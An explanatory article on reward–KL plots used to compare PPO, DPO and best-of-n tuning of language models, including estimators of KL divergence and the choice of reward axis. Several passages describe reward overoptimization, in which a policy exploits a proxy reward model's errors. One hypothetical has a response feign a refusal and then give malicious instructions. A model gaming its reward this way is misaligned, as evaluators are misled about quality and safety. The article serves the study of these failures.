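# Reward–KL frontiers: comparing PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling

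## What a reward–KL plot shows

A reward–KL frontier is a curve that shows how much reward a method of tuning language models can achieve at each distance from the starting model. The vertical axis is the reward, a score for the quality of the model's responses. The horizontal axis is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's output has drifted from the starting model's. Researchers use these curves to compare ways of turning a model that merely imitates text into one that gives the answers people prefer. The methods they usually compare are proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-n sampling.

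The plot includes KL because a higher reward alone doesn't show that a method is better. Suppose two teams tune the same chatbot. One reaches a mean reward of 2.0 and the other 2.2, but the second team's model has a KL eight times as large. The second method may be better, or the second team may just have trained for longer, and the first might have passed 2.2 had it continued. The second model may also have gained the extra 0.2 by producing repetitive text that happens to score well, or by losing skills the chatbot used to have. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily desirable.

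### Policies, rewards and KL

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model is the policy from which optimization starts, and drift is measured from it. It is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, meaning one trained on example answers written by people. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers typically train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. Under the standard formula, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

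KL from the reference is an average over responses drawn from the tuned policy. For each response, take the probability the tuned policy gives it, divide by the probability the reference model gives it, and take the logarithm:

KL = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π is the tuned policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the sum runs over all responses y to a prompt. Researchers then average this sum over prompts. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

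This is easy to work out by hand for a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Half shift | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Full shift | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Lopsided shift | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 1.61 |

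For the full shift, the sum is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), which comes to −0.183 + 0 + 0.458, or about 0.27 nats. The lopsided shift earns the same reward but drifts further because it also lowers the probability of B, which the full shift leaves unchanged. Always answering C earns the highest possible reward here, but the first 0.6 of extra reward adds only 0.27 nats, while the remaining 0.7 adds another 1.34.

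KL depends on the order of the two distributions. If the average runs over the reference model's responses instead, the KL for "always C" is infinite, because the reference model sometimes gives A and the tuned policy never does. KL is therefore not a true distance, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though practitioners often call it one. In the direction used for these plots, KL is large when the tuned policy favours text that is very unlikely under the reference model.

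### The objective the methods share

PPO and DPO start from the same goal, which is to maximize

expected reward − λ × KL from the reference.

The coefficient λ (many papers write β) sets how much reward a policy must gain to justify one more nat of drift. With λ = 1, the full shift in the table scores 1.03 and "always C" scores 0.39. With λ = 0.1, "always C" scores higher, at 1.84 against 1.27. Lowering λ moves the preferred policy to the right along the KL axis. The objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy, which reweights the reference distribution by exp(reward/λ).

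*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used this penalty in early work on language models to keep the policy from moving too far. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second purpose matters because the reward model was trained on a limited set of examples, and the accuracy of its scores far outside them is unknown.

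### PPO, DPO and best-of-n

PPO is an online method, meaning it trains on responses sampled from the current policy. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty. A separate value model predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from the reference model, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the latest batch. Two settings affect how much KL the policy accumulates. The first is the penalty coefficient, or a target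 KL that the program maintains by adjusting the coefficient during training. Three of the PPO policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained on one reward model had coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The second is training time, since under a weak penalty the policy keeps drifting for as long as training lasts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in recent work, is a variant of PPO without a learned value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

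DPO is an offline method that trains on a fixed dataset of response pairs in which someone has marked the better one. It uses no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. For each pair, the loss takes the log-ratio of tuned to reference probability for the preferred response, subtracts the same log-ratio for the rejected one, and multiplies the difference by a coefficient β, which serves as λ in the shared objective. Training increases this product. A product of about 2.2 corresponds to 90% confidence that the preferred response is better, which requires the two log-ratios to differ by 2.2 nats at β = 1 and by 22 nats at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore moves the policy further from the reference model. KL also depends on training time, so a single DPO run passes through many KL values before reaching its final one.

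Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. This procedure is still a policy, since it gives each response a definite probability. In the three-response example, the reference model returns C with probability 0.2, while best-of-2 returns it with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The only adjustable parameter is n. At n = 1 the policy is the reference model, and increasing n raises both the reward and the drift from the reference model, while requiring n times the sampling work on every query. KL grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n.

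### Reading the plot

Each point on the plot is one policy, with its mean reward on the vertical axis and its KL divergence from the reference model on the horizontal axis. The reference model is at the left edge, where KL is zero. Higher reward is better, and at equal reward lower KL is better, so the full shift in the table is better than the lopsided one. A method's curve comes from varying its tuning parameter and plotting the resulting policies.

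A reward–KL plot can follow policies through training or show only where each run ended. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) does the first. Its method, ABC, earned more reward than standard PPO-style training at almost every KL. The standard method's curve was hook-shaped because KL overshot and then fell. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plots only the end of each run and varies the penalty coefficient between runs. Higher KL did not always come with higher reward, which the paper takes as a sign of considerable noise in training. A frontier drawn through a handful of such points is noisy too, so small gaps between two curves are unreliable.

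One curve dominates another if it lies above it at every KL that both methods reach. Its method is then the better one, at least for that reward and reference model. If the curves cross, with one method ahead below 5 nats, say, and the other ahead above that, neither is better outright, and the choice depends on how much drift the user will accept. Sometimes the curves barely overlap. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed about 60,000 samples per prompt to take best-of-n to roughly 10 nats, a KL that PPO routinely reaches.

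### KL as a cost and KL as a dose

Treating points further left on the plot as better assumes that drift from the reference model, measured by KL, is bad because the policy loses capabilities the model had before tuning. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) state in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small KL is desirable because it implies that the reference model's capabilities largely survive.

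Lambert recounts experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills tracked KL closely across several kinds of training (R² = 0.96), even though they measured KL only on prompts from the new task. But they averaged over the starting model's responses, which is the reverse of the KL on the usual plot. For "always C", the usual KL is 1.61 nats, while theirs is infinite. The result supports the general idea that drift goes with forgetting, but it doesn't show how much forgetting to expect per nat on the usual plot.

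Some training methods don't try to keep the model close to its starting point. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason in long chains of steps, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that such a model can end up far from where it began and the restriction is unnecessary. It also uses a rule to check whether the final answer is correct, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward. Lambert reports that many reasoning projects now switch the penalty off. In that setting, a point far to the right of the plot is not obviously worse than one on the left.

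The other reading treats KL as a dose. The horizontal axis then measures optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a method has selected for the reward, and the curve shows how the score responds. The aim is to find the right dose rather than the smallest one. This reading matters most when the plotted score is not the one the method optimized. A method optimizes a proxy reward, which is learned and imperfect, while evaluators may judge the outcome by a gold reward, which they treat as the truth. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies at a range of KL penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. This decline is called overoptimization, and plotting KL as a dose is the natural way to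 display it.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same points. If KL is a cost, the full shift at 0.27 nats is better than the lopsided shift at 0.40. If KL is a dose, it is doubtful that the lopsided policy received a larger one, since its extra 0.12 nats did not come from selecting for reward. Gao and colleagues raise this objection to their own use of KL as an axis. They found KL a clean measure of optimization within one method, but advise against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

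### How the plot came into use

Early plots mostly showed how results changed with the amount of optimization, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had already compared PPO with best-of-n in an appendix. At the same average reward, people judged the two about equally good, though the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy. In a footnote, they proposed KL as a distance metric and gave the KL of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues later proved to be only an upper bound.

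Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted reward against the square root of KL and got nearly straight lines. They trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters with a penalty coefficient of only 0.001, so in practice training time determined the KL. They explained that a small change to a policy raises reward in proportion to the size of the change, while KL rises with the square of that size. In the table above, likewise, the half shift gains half as much reward as the full shift for about a quarter of the KL. From their plots, they inferred that the policy changes stayed small in this sense for most of the training. More speculatively, they suggested that the straight line might be an upper limit on reward at each KL.

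Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, which made it easy to track both proxy and gold reward as KL grew, for PPO and best-of-n. They also described KL as "a resource to be spent".

The 2023 DPO paper turned the plot into a test between algorithms. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs on a task of writing positive film reviews, varying the target KL from 3 to 12 for PPO and β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. They measured reward and KL every 100 steps and reported that DPO's curve dominated PPO's. In 2025, Beirami and colleagues described such tradeoff curves as customary.

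*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies the penalty for several online methods, including GRPO, and reports that its own method, DAR, dominates on all three datasets. But DAR penalizes drift from both the reference model and the current policy, and the paper plots a blend of the two KLs for DAR. The horizontal axis therefore measures something slightly different for DAR than for the other methods, which could explain some of DAR's apparent lead.

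## Choosing the reward to plot

The vertical axis can show the proxy reward, the gold reward or a win rate, which is the share of pairwise comparisons in which a policy's response beats a baseline's. This choice can mislead readers as easily as the choice of horizontal axis, because the ranking of two methods can reverse depending on which measure is plotted.

### The proxy reward

The proxy reward is the easiest score to plot, since training or sampling already produces it. It is also the right score for the narrow question of how much proxy reward a method obtained for its KL, but it does not show whether the responses got better.

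Part of any gain in proxy reward comes from selecting responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues consider the simplest case, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average on the gold reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. Best-of-n always picks the response with the highest proxy score, and the more responses it draws, the more that score tends to overstate the response's quality.

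For policies that follow the KL-penalized objective, the effect of a reward error depends on the penalty coefficient λ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares the tilted policies for the proxy and gold rewards. The proxy policy equals the gold policy reweighted by exp(error/λ), where the error is the proxy score minus the gold score. Suppose the proxy overrates one answer by one point and scores another correctly. The error then multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the other by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1.

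A method can therefore look better on the proxy axis just by exploiting these errors more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues came across a mild version of this. When they added a KL penalty to PPO, the proxy reward at a given KL went up, but the gold reward at that KL did not measurably change. A proxy plot alone would have made the penalized version look like the better method. (They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.)

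### The gold reward

Measured gold reward curves usually rise and then fall. If independent noise were the proxy's only flaw, the gold reward would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for a curve with at most one turning point: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

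Human judges would be the natural source of gold scores, but a curve needs many points and each point needs many judgments. The reward model that Gao and colleagues used in their place fitted into the experiment as follows:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and treated its scores as the truth.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the higher score always counted as the preferred response. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for validation.
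3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.
5. They shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The proxies needed a further correction, because labels that only name a winner carry no information about how close the contest was. They rescaled the proxy scores to fit a validation set whose labels did reflect the gold model's confidence.

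Getting a gold score in this setup only requires running a network, so it was practical for the researchers to change one ingredient at a time. They found, for instance, that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Because the scores are recentred, a policy that scores below zero is worse than the one optimization started from.

Using a gold model assumes that optimizing an imperfect copy of a network goes wrong in much the same way as optimizing an imperfect copy of human judgment. This is open to doubt because the gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share blind spots that people do not have. The labels were also cleaner than human ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set-up with open models and, in some runs, deliberately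 mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. They kept the gold model much larger than the proxies (7 billion parameters against at most 1.3 billion) because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The most serious gap is that the set-up cannot detect the gold model's own mistakes. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of small language-model judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict and some of which did not. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. It favoured the policies trained with non-reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. But when a different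 and larger judge compared stories from two of those settings, it preferred those policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. The gold judge also answers without reasoning and belongs to the same model family as the small judges, so its ranking may partly reflect shared biases. A high gold rating also did not rule out odd behaviour, since 94% of one policy's stories opened with the same line when its rating peaked.

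### Win rate

Win rates avoid the problem of choosing a reward scale, which arises when rewards are learned from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding a constant to every response's reward on one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. This matters little within one plot, because every policy evaluated on the same prompts shifts by the same amount. Stretching the whole scale evenly also preserves the order of the curves, but a nonlinear change of scale can reverse it.

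In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A steady policy gives them with probabilities 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, and a risky one with probabilities 0.45, 0 and 0.55. The rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Raising the reward of C to 4 keeps the three responses ranked in the same order.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Expected reward if C = 2 | Expected reward if C = 4 | Win rate against reference |
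|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.53 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 69% |
| Risky | 0.51 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 61% |

The steady policy has the higher expected reward on the first scale but the lower one on the second. The win rates, which count a tie as half a win, are the same on both scales because the judge here picks the response with the higher score. If the judge's probability of picking that response instead grew with the score gap, the change of scale would change the win rates too.

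Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure that preference data can justify. They require, first, that for a single prompt, response and baseline response, the measure rises with the probability that a judge prefers the response to the baseline. Second, across many prompts, responses and baselines, the measure must weight each by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rates meet both requirements, if "win rate" includes the average of any increasing function of the preference probability.

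Because of that proviso, the theorem does not settle the choice between a plain win rate and expected reward. Under the standard formula that links score gaps to preferences, averaging the log-odds of the probabilities gives exactly the policy's mean reward minus the baseline's. The case for expected reward is weaker if that formula is wrong, and it may be. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, but their actual preferences may differ.

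Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue against win rate with a hypothetical example about safety. Someone asks for help with something malicious. One response gives the instructions directly, and another opens with "I cannot help with that" and then gives them anyway. The second might win every comparison against the first, but it is still unacceptable. A policy that learned to respond this way could have an excellent win rate and be almost as dangerous as before. Comparing it with a baseline that really refused would reveal the problem, but win rate still measures only which response is better, and both can be bad. Expected reward helps here only if its values mean something in absolute terms, as they can when a model grades responses against a written rubric. A reward learned purely from comparisons has no natural threshold at which an answer becomes safe.

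The choice of baseline also affects the shape of the curve. Against a weak baseline, good policies all have win rates near 100%, which hides the differences between them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using a strong baseline, a policy trained directly on the gold model's preferences. The choice of judge matters too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calls human win rate the gold standard but notes that it is costly and can be biased by the size and make-up of the pool of raters.

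### What to plot for DPO

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it has no proxy score of the usual kind, only an implicit reward that Rafailov and colleagues define as β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Plotting this reward against KL would be useless because its average over the policy's own responses is, by definition, β times the KL from the reference. Every DPO run with the same β therefore falls on the same straight line. With β = 0.1, a policy at 10 nats has a mean implicit reward of 1.0 regardless of the quality of its answers.

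The implicit reward is also rather poor at ranking other responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared it with separately trained reward models on five kinds of unfamiliar data. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tries to explain this weakness. Good accuracy also does not imply a good policy. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies that were better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones did not write better responses.

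A common alternative is to score DPO with the reward model that PPO was trained on. This puts both methods on one axis, but PPO optimized that score directly and DPO did not. If PPO scores higher, it may have found better answers or just exploited more of the reward model's errors. Any comparison with the best attainable curve for that reward has the same problem. A DPO policy can fall below the curve because it optimized poorly or because its training data implied a slightly different reward.

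Using an outside judge removes PPO's advantage. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO-type policies with those in the dataset, and treated the win rate as a proxy for gold reward. The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, so overoptimization evidently does not require a separate reward model. Other papers use a gold reward model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) trains one on human preferences, reports 75.2% accuracy on validation data, and converts its scores into win rates. The model therefore disagrees with the human label about a quarter of the time, though human labels are themselves noisy.

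Tang and colleagues offer the best example of a fair comparison. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on human preferences and used it to relabel the whole dataset. The online method used a smaller preference model trained on those labels, while the offline method trained on the labelled pairs directly, so both started from the same information about the gold model's preferences. Both methods also used the same loss function, which is closely related to DPO's. Tang and colleagues then used the gold model to compare both methods against the same baseline on 2,048 prompts.

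### How preference data limits the gold curve

Giving both methods the same information matters because the amount of preference data limits how high a gold curve can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the limit in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The policy learns about the rewards only from M pairwise comparisons, chosen without knowing which prompt will come up, and its KL from the reference may not exceed K. Its average gain in gold reward over the reference is then at most

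σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The two terms inside the minimum have separate proofs. The first limit holds even for a policy with access to every gold reward. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ√(2K). This is the square-root growth that appeared in the early plots. The second limit comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The expected maximum of N independent normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and a slightly more careful count replaces N with 1 + 2pM.

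Suppose p is 1%. With 5,000 comparisons the second term is 4.6, so the gain can never exceed 3.0σ, and any KL beyond 4.6 nats is wasted. With 500,000 comparisons the term is 9.2 and the limit is 4.3σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons, with a suitable proxy, comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). This is hard to apply literally because p is a stylized quantity that nobody can measure from a real dataset. The formula also gives only an upper limit. With the ideal proxy in this model, more optimization never lowers the gold reward, so the falls in real curves come from flaws in real proxies.

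To test the predicted growth with M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with each proxy on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. When they fitted curves to these peaks for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The other proxies gave similar results, and so did reweighting the sampled responses to approximate the tilted policy.

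There is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. In that first case, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square-root version. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences were reversed, the square-root fits fell to around 95–96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The noiseless results for the two larger proxies, however, favour the square root. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the variety of prompts grew along with M, and either could have caused the improvement. They also trained no policies, so it is still open whether PPO or DPO peaks grow in the same way.

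Gold curves are comparable only when the proxies behind them were trained on the same preference data. If one team trains its proxy on 5,000 comparisons and another on 500,000, the second team's curve may go higher even if its algorithm is no better. Under the formula, with p at 1%, the two ceilings are identical up to 4.6 nats and differ only beyond that, so the extra data would make the second team's method look unusually good at high KL. For PPO and best-of-n, the simplest safeguard is to use the same proxy for both. DPO should be trained on the same labelled pairs as that proxy.

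## Measuring a trained model's KL from the reference

The formula for KL sums over every possible response to a prompt, and a language model can produce infinitely many. Nobody can compute that sum exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate it from samples. The procedure is the same for PPO, GRPO and DPO models:

1. Choose a set of prompts that played no part in training.
2. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the tuned model.
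3. Run every response through both models, and record the log-probability that each model gives each token, including the token that ends the response.
4. At each token, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the tuned model's. Add up these differences over the whole response.
5. Average the totals over the responses to each prompt, and then over prompts.

The reward model can score the same responses, so one batch of samples gives both the KL and the mean reward for a point on the plot. PPO and GRPO already generate samples during training, and their software usually logs a KL based on them. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends watching this KL and the mean reward before anything else. Any log-ratios recorded during DPO training are computed on responses from the preference dataset. Their average is not the KL because the tuned policy did not generate those responses.

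### Why the token differences add up

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

π(y) = π(y₁) · π(y₂ | y₁) · … · π(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1})

The last token, y_T, is the one that ends the response. The reference model's probability factors in the same way. Taking logarithms turns both products into sums, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

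log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = Σ_t log [ π(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) ]

Here y_<t is the text before token t. The KL is the average of the left side over the tuned policy's responses. To average the right side, first hold y_<t fixed and average over the next token alone. The result is, by definition, the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Then average over the texts that the tuned policy writes:

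KL = Σ_t E [ KL( π(· | y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | y_<t) ) ]

The chain rule for KL adds up the KL from each part of a response, weighted by how often the tuned model reaches that part. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No" and then explains. The reference model starts with "Yes" half the time and the tuned model 80% of the time, which contributes 0.19 nats. If the KL between the models' explanations is 0.1 nats after "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", the total is 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.37 nats. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the tuned model's probabilities, so a given difference counts for less in text that the tuned model rarely writes.

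### Choosing an estimator

Step 4 uses the plain log-ratio. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but a single response can give a value far from the true KL or even below zero. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes two alternatives with less random variation. Write r for π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the usual ratio. The three estimators are then

k1 = −log r,  k2 = (log r)²/2,  k3 = r − 1 − log r.

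k1 is the plain log-ratio. k2 is never negative and is nearly unbiased when the two policies are close. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the tuned policy's responses, r averages Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y), which equals 1 if the tuned policy gives every response some probability. The addition therefore averages zero. It reduces the variation because r is small when −log r is large, and it keeps the estimate from going negative because log r never exceeds r − 1.

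In the three-response example, the full shift changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under the reference model to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 under the tuned policy. The estimators behave as follows for this shift.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| k2 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
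| k3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was small, with estimates 0.2% too high on average. At a true KL of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high. The standard deviation was 2 times the KL for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, so k3 still looked best, but its advantage over k1 was much smaller.

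At the KL values common on reward–KL plots, k3 becomes noisier than k1. With the same kind of normal distributions at 6 nats, the standard deviation is about 3.5 nats for k1 and about 400 for k3. The difference comes from r, which becomes enormous for responses that are likely under the reference model but that the tuned policy almost never produces.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model and proposed a better estimator based on the chain rule. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then sums these values. This removes the randomness from sampling the next token, but not from sampling the text before it. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and they prove that its variance is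 no higher than that of k1. It needs both models' full next-token distributions, but models already compute these when they generate or score text, so the extra computation is small.

For the test, they used DPO to tune GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and used them to simulate many smaller measurements. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of those measurements' KL estimates, in nats.

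| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact per-token sum | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 is unbiased in theory, but here it came out 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in computing r. They also tried adding r − 1 with the best possible weight instead of a weight of 1, and it was no better than k1.

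k3 has another weakness when the tuned policy completely stops giving some responses, because r then no longer averages 1. For "always C", r is 0.2 every time, and k3 gives 0.81 nats instead of the correct 1.61.

These results concern k3 on whole responses, but training software usually applies it to single tokens, where the two models are much closer together. In the normal-distribution case, 300 independent tokens with 0.02 nats each also total 6 nats, but the standard deviation of the total is about 0.5 for k3 and still 3.5 for k1. k3 will probably vary more on real tokens, because a single token to which the tuned policy gives almost no probability can still produce a huge r. The exact per-token sum avoids this risk.

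The GPT-2 results also show how many samples a measurement needs. The k1 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.16 nats over 512 prompts, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a single response. A standard error of 0.1 nats would take about 1,300 responses with k1 and about 620 with the exact sum. These figures hold the prompts fixed, and a new set of prompts would add variation.

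The choice of estimator can also affect training, because the KL penalty is computed from an estimate. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a penalty based on k1 and 18 with one based on the exact sum, using an online method simpler than PPO. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the exact-sum group. Two teams running nominally the same algorithm can therefore get different frontiers if their penalties use different estimators.

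### Errors that move a point sideways

Plotting KL per token instead of per response can reduce the plotted value by a factor of several hundred. Suppose a model drifts by 0.02 nats per token and its responses average 300 tokens. Its KL per response is 6 nats, which the best-of-n formula gives for an n of about 1,100. If the plot showed 0.02 instead, the model would appear to have drifted less than best-of-2, which has a KL of 0.19 nats by the same formula.

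KL figures are easy to confuse because training programs report them both per response and per token. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, does both. According to its *PPO Trainer* documentation, the PPO penalty is the coefficient times the sum of the token terms over the response. The GRPO code, *grpo_trainer.py*, instead logs k3 averaged over all tokens in the batch. The same drift could appear as 6 nats in one log and 0.02 in the other. The GRPO program also logs no KL when the penalty coefficient is zero, so models trained without a penalty need a separate measurement. The PPO program logs a second KL, between consecutive versions of the policy, which does not involve the reference model.

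Multiplying a per-token KL figure by the average response length gives the KL per response only if the per-token figure is the total log-ratio divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 1 nat, and another has 500 tokens and 15 nats. The average per response is 8 nats. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total tokens gives 16/600 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 300 gives 8 again. Averaging the two responses' own rates, 0.01 and 0.03, gives 0.02, and multiplying that by 300 gives 6 nats instead of 8.

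Longer responses also raise the KL. At a constant 0.02 nats per token, going from 300 to 600 tokens doubles the KL from 6 to 12 nats, and the matching n in the best-of-n formula rises from about 1,100 to about 440,000. A model that becomes wordier during training therefore moves right on the plot even if its drift per token stays the same. The plot should include this movement because the shared objective penalizes the KL of the whole response.

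Capping response length leaves some of this drift unmeasured. Every term in the chain rule is zero or positive, so cutting responses short can lower the KL but never raise it. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* caps summaries at 64 tokens and dialogue responses at 256, which makes KL values hard to compare across its tasks. In one of its experiments, training without a penalty for drift from the initial model led to unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them had no end token.

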